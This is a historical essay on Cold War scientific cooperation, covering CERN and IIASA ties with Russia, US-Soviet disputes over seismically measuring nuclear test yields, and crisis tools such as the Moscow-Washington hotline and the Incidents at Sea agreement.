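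CERN's final break with Russia required only a decision not to renew their cooperation agreement. CERN (2023) explains that its cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In December 2023 the council voted to let the Russian agreement expire on 30 November 2024. According to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), 17 members voted to end the agreement, six abstained and none voted to keep it.

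CERN's managers had warned the council that 55 of the scientists were "mission critical" for running the Large Hadron Collider. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that Russia had also promised equipment and other contributions worth 50 million Swiss francs for upgrades, which CERN and its partners now had to cover. The governments accepted these losses. About 90 scientists found posts with European or American institutions and could stay, because CERN had cut ties with Russian institutes but not with Russian citizens.

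In June 2024 CERN's council nevertheless decided to keep its agreement with JINR, the institute in Dubna. A CERN spokesman told Swissinfo that JINR, like CERN, is an international organisation. Ukraine's delegate replied that Russia dominates it, and figures in Physics Today support him. Russia supplies nearly 80% of the budget and 93% of the employees. Cooperation is much reduced, because the two institutes cannot start joint projects and only scientists who were already involved may take part, which shuts out new students. CERN's guidance page for visiting researchers, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, confirms that the restrictions of March 2022 still apply.

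The critics' case against JINR, in Dubna, has since grown. Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* covers a 2026 report by Tetiana Berger-Hrynova, a Ukrainian-born physicist working in France. She argues that JINR's research and training helped make Dubna a centre of arms production, and that JINR's 321 scientists at CERN could pass on advanced technology. JINR's administration would not comment. Defenders of CERN's link with JINR worry that young Russian physicists who cannot go to Geneva may end up in military work instead.

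CERN broke with Russia over the war in Ukraine, although it had kept working with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, told Physics Today that the Cold War had been cold, whereas this is "a hot war". That explains much of the change, but the Soviet war in Afghanistan was a hot war too. CERN may have responded differently to Ukraine because the war was in Europe and European governments controlled its council, where Russia had no vote. At IIASA, the Soviet Union had chaired the council and could block its decisions, so the other members could not simply let Soviet membership lapse.

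IIASA kept its Russian member after 2022. IIASA's *Pleas for peace* reports that the institute's director general signed a letter in *Nature* urging Western institutions to end collaboration with military implications but keep other scientific ties. The Russian and Ukrainian academies were both members at the time. IIASA still lists the Russian academy as a member, along with the US National Science Foundation. China is also a member and will double its contribution from 2026, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which describes a year of financial strain. Russia also still takes part in ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

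### What did working together add?

Scientists can exchange papers without a shared building or budget, so a joint institute has to offer something more. One benefit of IIASA was that it brought together people who would not have looked for each other. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Soviet mathematician, came for different projects, met there in 1981, and wrote at least thirteen papers together at the institute. IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years* credits US–Soviet work of this kind with making population forecasts more reliable.

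The institute also built shared tools. From 1975 to 1979 it worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on computer models that combined economic growth, pollution and risk. Hutter, in *Extending Systems Analysis to Public Policy Planning*, describes this as part of a wider effort to standardise planning methods. A later model, RAINS, calculated how air pollution spread and what it would cost to reduce. Since 1986 negotiators have used it under an air pollution treaty that both blocs had signed in 1979. If each bloc had brought its own model, they could have argued over whose forecasts were right. RAINS is the closest thing at IIASA to a shared evaluation standard, and the institute took more than a decade to reach that point.

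Some conversations could hardly have taken place on paper. At an IIASA conference in 1983, Soviet scholars began to publicly discuss the economist Nikolai Kondratieff, whose theories Stalin had condemned. In physics, collaboration also produced equipment, which an exchange of papers would not have done. Russia melted down more than a million brass shell casings from old Soviet naval stocks and machined them into parts for a detector at CERN. It delivered the parts in 2002 and 2003, long after the Cold War.

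East–West cooperation does not deserve credit for all of IIASA's successes. Western scientists led the work behind one of its most praised early results, on an insect that was destroying North American forests, and they could have done it without Soviet colleagues.

### The sceptics' case

Some officials in Washington and Moscow opposed IIASA from the start, and spying was a common worry. Staff suspected several colleagues, Western as well as Eastern, of working for intelligence services, and Raiffa chose to tolerate them. McDonald thinks the Eastern ones were mostly there to watch their own citizens. Some people who know the classified American evidence say it fully justified the withdrawal, while others call the evidence an embarrassment to US intelligence. Andropov's support could suggest that the KGB valued its access, although Gvishiani's lobbying explains his support just as well. I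 give the most weight to the National Academy of Sciences, which read the evidence and still wanted to stay, but it was also defending its own project.

The complaint about reciprocity is harder to dismiss, because the founders had built the imbalance in. Key people on both sides believed that the Americans could teach the Soviets about managing large systems, and that this would benefit everyone. An administration that wanted to put pressure on the Soviet economy could reasonably disagree.

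The Soviets also wanted prestige. Gvishiani could win support for the institute at home partly because it might raise East Germany's standing, and it did give East Germany a place equal to West Germany's. But this was a small concession by the West, because the two German states formally recognised each other less than three months after the signing.

The critics have a weaker case on the quality of the research. The National Science Foundation commissioned outside reviews in the 1970s, and many others followed. According to McDonald, the reviews found both good and weak projects, and every review ended in further support.

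Whether IIASA improved relations between the blocs is more doubtful. Zuckerman, who had helped found it, wrote in 1988 that there was so far "little to boast about" on East–West understanding. McDonald disagrees and calls the bridge-building a success, but mainly by the modest test that scientists from both sides worked together productively for 17 years of the Cold War. He also concedes there is little evidence that their better understanding systematically reached policymakers. One exception came very late, in 1989, when an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev asked IIASA to bring Eastern and Western economists together to discuss Soviet reform. Gorbachev made little use of the results, but Boris Yeltsin used more of them, and in November 1991 he made Petr Aven, a member of the project, Russia's minister for foreign economic relations.

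## How did the superpowers agree on measuring nuclear tests?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They took another sixteen years to agree on how to measure each other's explosions. For much of that time Washington accused Moscow of breaking the limit, mainly because American officials had not fully corrected for the difference between Soviet rock and the rock under Nevada.

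### The experts' first attempt

In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They recommended a worldwide network of similar, highly sensitive seismograph stations that would share their data. They also introduced the idea of arrays, groups of instruments that detect faint signals better than a single one. But they had evidence from only one contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957 in Nevada. More American tests that autumn gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed. The United States asked to reopen the findings, and the Soviet Union suspected it of backing out.

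The two sides were soon arguing about calibration. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan. The Soviet delegation reported that the signal matched a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier conditions. Albert Latter, an American physicist, did not accept this because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. In *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) think the Soviet report makes sense now that seismologists know how much the rock in the two countries differs. But few details emerged until the 1990s, so Latter had no good way to check the claim.

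### How to read a yield from a seismogram

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of the first few seconds of the wave at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude, *m*. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means ten times the ground motion. Explosions of known yield supply the constants in the equation

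*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises with each tenfold increase in yield. To estimate an unknown yield from a measured magnitude *m*, seismologists rearrange the equation: log₁₀ *Y* = (*m* − *a*) / *b*.

The value of *a* depends on the rock beneath the test site. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold, solid rock that absorbs much less. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the magnitude bias.

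For magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons, Khalturin et al. quote *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for Semipalatinsk and *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada curve would calculate log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 467 kilotons, so the legal test would look like a threefold violation. Slightly different coefficients in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) give about 420 kilotons, so the problem does not depend on the exact coefficients.

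Analysts can fix this by subtracting the bias from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada curve. The answer is very sensitive to the size of the correction:

| Correction to the Soviet magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons, which was a warning that the formula could overestimate explosions at other sites.

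Soviet analysts risked the opposite error, underestimating American tests. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* describes a station at Borovoye, in Kazakhstan, that began continuously monitoring Nevada in 1960 from 10,000 kilometres away. If its analysts had used the Semipalatinsk curve to estimate the yield of a 150-kiloton Nevada test, they would have got about 44 kilotons, so a large American violation could have looked legal.

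### From a calibration error to a charge of cheating

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. Its 150-kiloton limit on test yields had little to do with seismology. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

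To calibrate their measurements, the two sides agreed that on ratification each would give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area. But the United States did not ratify the treaty. President Carter preferred to seek a complete ban, while President Reagan opposed further limits and wanted better verification of this one first. So the exchange did not take place until June 1988. The treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported, so many experts doubted the value of these figures.

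Both countries said they would respect the limit starting in 1976. The US Air Force, which ran the American monitoring network, soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That was reasonable for military planners, who want to know the worst a rival may be doing, but it was a bad basis for accusations because it made legal tests near the limit look illegal.

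Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, reported that the official correction was 0.2. Jack Evernden, a government seismologist, had helped to demonstrate the bias in the early 1970s. The Defense Department cleared that work for publication, but the government would not accept it. He and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst, checked the correction with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and lose little energy to hot rock below. They calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both P waves and Rayleigh waves. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times higher than the Rayleigh waves. The two methods agreed best with a correction of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. A separate method, based partly on P-wave arrival times that the Soviets had published for decades, also gave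 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

The magnitude of the largest Soviet tests was about 5.8 just after the limit took effect and later rose to 6.2. On Evernden and Marsh's Nevada curve, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to about 355 kilotons with the official correction and about 173 with a larger correction of 0.45. Officials who trusted the smaller, official correction had reason for alarm, and during the 1980s the executive branch repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations to Congress.

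The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, disagreed. Its director told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had found no evidence of Soviet cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. Such estimates are expected when a country tests close to the limit, because random error makes about half the estimates too high for tests of exactly 150 kilotons.

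Evernden and Marsh could not entirely rule out that the Soviets had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that local rock or small errors in the curve explained the excess, which seems plausible to me, since increasing the correction by about 0.05 would remove it. They also argued that the Soviets would have gained no technical advantage from the extra 25 kilotons.

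American officials also misread the random error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a country testing at 300 would have had less than one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or below, and the same chance of a reading above 600. A smaller violation would have been harder to detect. By my calculation, a 200-kiloton test would have measured below the 150-kiloton limit about one time in five, though a series of five such tests would almost certainly have produced at least one reading above it.

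Distrust of seismology had some basis. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explains that remote seismic methods did not give yields accurately enough for effective verification. Seismologists replied that they could do better by combining independent measurements. If *Z* methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*, so a factor of two falls to 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. However, this reduces only random error. Systematic error remains however many measurements are combined, just as it would between two countries' AI tests with different setups. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore recommended calibrating the test sites above all, and concluded that seismic estimates could then match the best on-site method.

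Administration witnesses called that report "flawed" but gave no technical evidence, even when the congressional committee asked for it. Several of the critics had interests of their own. Gregory van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that wanted a test ban. I give Livermore's dissent more weight because the laboratory depended on nuclear testing and had little reason to excuse the Soviets.

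### Practising with the weather network

Meanwhile, scientists from both blocs were designing the sort of network that the experts of 1958 had wanted. In July 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work on detecting and identifying underground explosions. Ola Dahlman of Sweden was chairing the group by the mid-1980s. American, Soviet and Chinese experts were among those who attended the group's March 1986 session (Conference on Disarmament, 1986).

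The group divided its work among five study groups, each with two convenors. A Canadian and an East German led the one on seismic stations. A West German worked with a Czechoslovak on which data to exchange, and a Norwegian with a Bulgarian on how to exchange the more detailed records.

From October to December 1984 the group ran its first large trial. Stations sent short summaries of their readings, such as each wave's arrival time and size, over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. Experimental data centres then combined the readings into bulletins of earthquakes and explosions. Most of the procedures worked. The weather network carried the data without distortion in many parts of the world, although some areas needed further development. Summaries were much easier to send than full recordings, but other countries had to rely on each station's own reading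 of its instruments.

In the second trial, in 1991, countries also exchanged the seismic recordings themselves. *Regional detection performance during GSETT-2* (1991), from the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, reports that 34 countries and 60 stations took part, with data for 42 consecutive days. A third trial began full operation in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and its methods were used in the monitoring network of the 1996 treaty.

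The group still had political disputes. In March 1986 some delegations wanted to tie its work to progress towards a complete ban, and others replied that this lay outside its technical responsibilities. The experts kept the work going by recording both views and proposing dates for their next session. However, the argument over 150 kilotons was outside the group's mandate, and the group's trials did little to settle it.

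### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing in the summer of 1985 and said verification would not prevent a ban. On 22 May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed that American and Soviet scientists put seismometers near each other's main test sites. Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got the government's approval for the basic idea within six days.

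The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and an American team opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. By the end of August, three stations stood about 200 kilometres from the test site (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). Soviet workers later drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where high-frequency instruments would pick up less surface noise.

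Moscow also saw the publicity value. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a resolution from the day the first station opened, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered a *Pravda* interview with him and a television report from a station. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one of the San Diego seismologists said he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but thought the experiments could still be valuable.

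When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off the stations around each test. An officer flew in beforehand to seal the instruments, and another returned the next day. The Americans had trouble getting back to the stations, which were not running for about half of the next two months. While this rule applied, the project's scientists never directly recorded a Soviet weapons test.

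Seismologists could use stations in Kazakhstan to record American tests, whose yields the US government knew, and work out how much of the signal the rock absorbed. A P wave loses about as much energy going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would going the other way, so they could then use that loss to correct the signals of Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

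In September 1987 the two teams also set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. Two 9-ton charges produced magnitudes of about 3.1. A 20-ton charge produced only 2.7 because it blew out at the surface. Yield estimates therefore depend on how well the explosion is buried as well as on the rock.

The American government would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring system it preferred. The Soviet government refused, so the seismologists had only seven days in the country and stayed in California, where they chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. Velikhov invited specialists from Los Alamos and Livermore to a workshop on both measuring methods in February 1987, but they did not come.

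The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote on 8 August 1986 to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Congress dropped the measure shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The council was describing its own influence, but the timing makes some effect believable.

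### Two explosions in 1988

Washington wanted the Soviets to see CORRTEX, a system that measures an explosion from about ten metres away. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled beside the one that contains the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The Reagan administration expected these estimates to be accurate within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock.

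CORRTEX needed calibration too. When analysts used 4.5 milliseconds of data from Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, their estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. With a shorter stretch of data, chosen from experience with earlier tests, the average was 60. Near the treaty limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the crushed end of the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Soviets complained that visitors would have to rely on their hosts for information about the rock and the position of the bomb, and a cheating host could mislead them.

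In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The two sides decided to test their methods against each other, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode a device at its own site while scientists from both measured the explosion. The two governments agreed to the plan at the Washington summit that December.

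On 17 August 1988 several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Nevada explosion. Press reports gave the CORRTEX readings as about 155 to 163 kilotons, nominally over the limit. Soviet seismologists got 140 kilotons using the distant measurements that Washington had called unreliable. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The American ambassador to the talks said the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem. He was probably right, since even the highest reading was only 16% above the Soviet one, but American officials had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests.

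The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and seismologists later estimated its yield at about 112 kilotons. That same day, the White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The claim was early, since the data from the second test were only hours old.

The US government would not publish the yield of the Soviet test or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier ones, although the Soviets had reportedly agreed to their release. Outside seismologists could instead use the yields of many past tests, which a Soviet journal printed in 1989. A Norwegian station had recorded waves through the Earth's crust from four of the more recent tests, and all four recordings matched the published yields within a factor of 1.3, as good as the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. The sample was small and the yields were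 the Soviets' own figures, but false figures would have had to match the Norwegian recordings.

In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration softened the old charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. New protocols allowed both CORRTEX and seismic stations inside the testing country for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990.

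### Did science or politics settle it?

Technical agreement came long before political agreement. Seismologists had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, but the government adopted a weak correction in 1977 and was still reporting likely violations in June 1988. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete ban used the uncertainty to delay it. They quote a former Pentagon official, writing in 1988, who said that some in government saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages. The method works only at a prepared site, so it cannot catch secret tests, and working on it took time away from verifying a complete ban. Many officials may still have sincerely distrusted the seismic estimates.

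Gorbachev made a large difference to access. It is hard to imagine American seismologists near Semipalatinsk in 1983, or a Soviet delegation watching a nuclear test in Nevada. But American decisions also limited access. In 1979, under Brezhnev, the Soviets accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The United States then withdrew the offer because controls on technology exports after the invasion of Afghanistan prevented it from supplying the equipment. In 1987, the White House also rejected a congressional plan for 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, which the Soviets seemed willing to accept.

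Moscow had reasons beyond the experimental results for accepting CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the testing moratorium failed to win over Washington, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted "not to offend" the Americans while the two sides negotiated cuts in missiles and conventional forces. On this account, the Soviets gave way on measurement because those cuts mattered more to them.

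The technical work shaped what politicians could do once they were willing to act. Congress could point to working stations in Kazakhstan, and the negotiators of the 1996 treaty could take over a network that seismologists had been testing since 1984. The Americans never used the rules for measuring tests near 150 kilotons on a Soviet weapon, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, before the 150-kiloton treaty came into force.

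## How did Cold War rivals warn each other of crises and accidents?

Washington and Moscow took sixteen years to agree on how to measure each other's nuclear tests, but a warning about a stray missile has to arrive within minutes. Between 1963 and 1987 they arranged in advance how to send such warnings, setting up a text link between the two leaders, a list of nuclear accidents to report, rules for navies that met at sea, and two permanently staffed offices. These arrangements dealt with weapons and armed forces and did not oblige either side to report an accident at a civilian power station. In April 1986, Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had told anyone abroad about the accident.

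### A teletype between two leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word message in which Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first offered a settlement. Moscow sent a tougher message before the White House had finished its reply. According to Electrospaces (2012), a website about secure communications, both leaders then resorted to communicating through the media because they were short of time.

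The idea of a direct link between Washington and Moscow predated the Cuban missile crisis. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. In July 1962 the Soviet Union also called for better communication between leaders, but only as part of a programme of general disarmament. After the crisis, the United States proposed the link as a separate measure, and Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*.

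For the hotline, the two governments chose a teletype, a machine that prints messages typed on a distant keyboard, rather than the red telephone people often picture. Officials feared that leaders talking by telephone might lose their tempers, decide too quickly or be misled by a bad translation, whereas written messages would give them time to think.

Diplomats signed the hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding*, in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Its technical annex sets out how two distrustful governments could share one system. Messages travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators used a radio circuit through Tangier to coordinate, and could switch messages to it if the cable failed. Each side wrote in its own language, so the Americans gave Moscow four sets of English-language teletype equipment and received four Russian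 sets in return.

Encryption was more sensitive. Each side prepared the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave them to the other's embassy to send home, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere. The annex relied on the recommendations of the international telegraph and radio committees for the circuits, so the superpowers built their first crisis link on technical standards they already shared.

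The link opened on 30 August 1963. Operators tested it every hour with passages of literature and other texts that nobody could mistake for a political hint. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, which entered service in 1978, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* required machines of the same make and model at both ends, and provided for further reviews as technology changed.

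### What the leaders used it for

For almost four years the hotline carried nothing of substance. Then, on 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and Premier Aleksei Kosygin asked President Lyndon Johnson to press Israel to stop fighting. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that his message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. Translation, discussion and drafting took most of an hour. According to an archival note on Johnson's (1967) *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson approved the reply at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and their Soviet counterparts had it two minutes later.

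The two sides had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, none longer than 500 words. On 6 June Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American forces had joined the war, and pointed out that Moscow knew where his aircraft carriers were. The Soviets asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had attacked Egypt. The crews reported that the planes had not, and the Soviet media dropped the charge.

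Two days later Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and to assure him that the American forces heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Kosygin had not yet heard of the attack. He passed the assurance on to Egypt and told Johnson so. Johnson had explained an alarming military move in advance, which was close to what the hotline's designers had in mind.

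The hotline could not speed up the governments at either end. On the night of 5 June the Soviet leadership agreed on its ceasefire conditions, but about ten hours passed before Kosygin's message left Moscow. Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were waiting for instructions sent through slower channels, and a deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned New York on an unprotected line to tell them new orders were coming.

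Kosygin also used the hotline to make a threat on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. He warned that the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson made no counter-threat on the line, but he ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the fighting. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the war ended that day.

By the next Middle East war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline. In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, Simon and Simon (2020) count 30 messages between President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that month, only eight of them sent on the hotline. Brezhnev used the hotline when a ceasefire was collapsing and he had begun to doubt Nixon's word. Simon and Simon infer that it had become a symbol, which a leader used to signal that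 he was speaking privately and sincerely, and to invite the other to treat him as trustworthy for the time being.

The dates suggest that trust was limited. Five of the eight hotline messages went out on 23 October and the other three on 26 and 27 October. In between, the leaders conducted the most dangerous exchange of the war without the hotline. Brezhnev threatened to act alone and send Soviet troops to the region, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide.

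### A list of accidents to report

A hotline between leaders is of little use unless both sides have agreed what to report on it. During the strategic arms talks of 1969–72, the U.S. and Soviet delegations worried that a technical fault, a misread signal or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war. They set up one working group on the hotline and another on what to tell each other after an accident. The second group's work became the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971.

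Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner had to try at once to disarm or destroy it. Each side also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. Each had to give advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country. The hotline was the main channel for urgent messages.

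Each side decided for itself whether its own problems were serious enough to report. On 9 November 1979 a training program on American warning computers made it look as if a massive Soviet missile attack had begun. Staff recognised the mistake within minutes, and the news soon reached the press. Brezhnev wrote privately to President Jimmy Carter to complain that such errors were extremely dangerous. An official who discovers that an alarm was false can easily justify not reporting it because the danger has passed, even though the rival may have seen bombers preparing to take off and still not know why.

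### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The U.S. and Soviet navies had more frequent accidents. In the 1960s their crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a collision between Soviet warships and the USS *Walker*, a destroyer that was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier's flight operations. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes over another carrier, the USS *Essex*, killing its whole crew.

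In March 1968 the United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The rules required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and of any vessel launching aircraft. A ship could follow another to spy on it, but only at a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. To explain what they were doing, captains used the International Code of Signals, in which each combination of flags or lights means the same thing in every language, or other signals that the two navies had agreed.

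According to FAS, each navy generally gave three to five days' notice under the agreement of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, they exchanged information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and delegations met every year to review the record. At an early meeting, the delegations found that the rules against mock attacks protected only military ships, and a protocol of May 1973 extended them to civilian vessels.

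The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. It also did not cover encounters between submarines, the quietest and most secret part of each fleet. The United States had insisted on leaving such encounters out, according to *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry.

Within two years, Pedrozo reports, incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty. During the war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The best-known failure came in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed, a right the two governments had never agreed on.

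The agreement's hardest political test was the yearly review in 1980. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in April the US Navy counted eight violations by Soviet ships and aircraft around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing the review. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued that postponement might let the Soviets claim that the Americans had broken the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation was in Moscow two weeks later.

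The Americans cut back on the hospitality, but the talks continued as before. In 1980 they turned down lavish outings beyond Moscow, and in 1981 they took their Soviet visitors to a museum and a home-and-garden shop in Virginia. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He also said the US Navy had changed how its own pilots approached Soviet bombers.

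### Two offices and a fax link

By the 1980s Warner was a senator, and he and his colleague Sam Nunn pressed for permanent offices to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev took up the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement in September 1987. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in Moscow.

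The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* gave the centers deliberately routine work. Their staff exchanged notices over a dedicated fax link, with each side writing in its own language. At first the notices covered only the missile launches that the agreements of 1971 and 1972 already required each side to announce. The centers had no role in managing crises and did not replace the hotline, which was still for the heads of government.

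The centres grew partly because the agreement let the parties add new kinds of notice without renegotiating it, and let either side send additional messages as a gesture of goodwill. Representatives of the centres had to meet at least once a year. The governments soon added the inspection notices required by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then notices under later arms treaties, including the one limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

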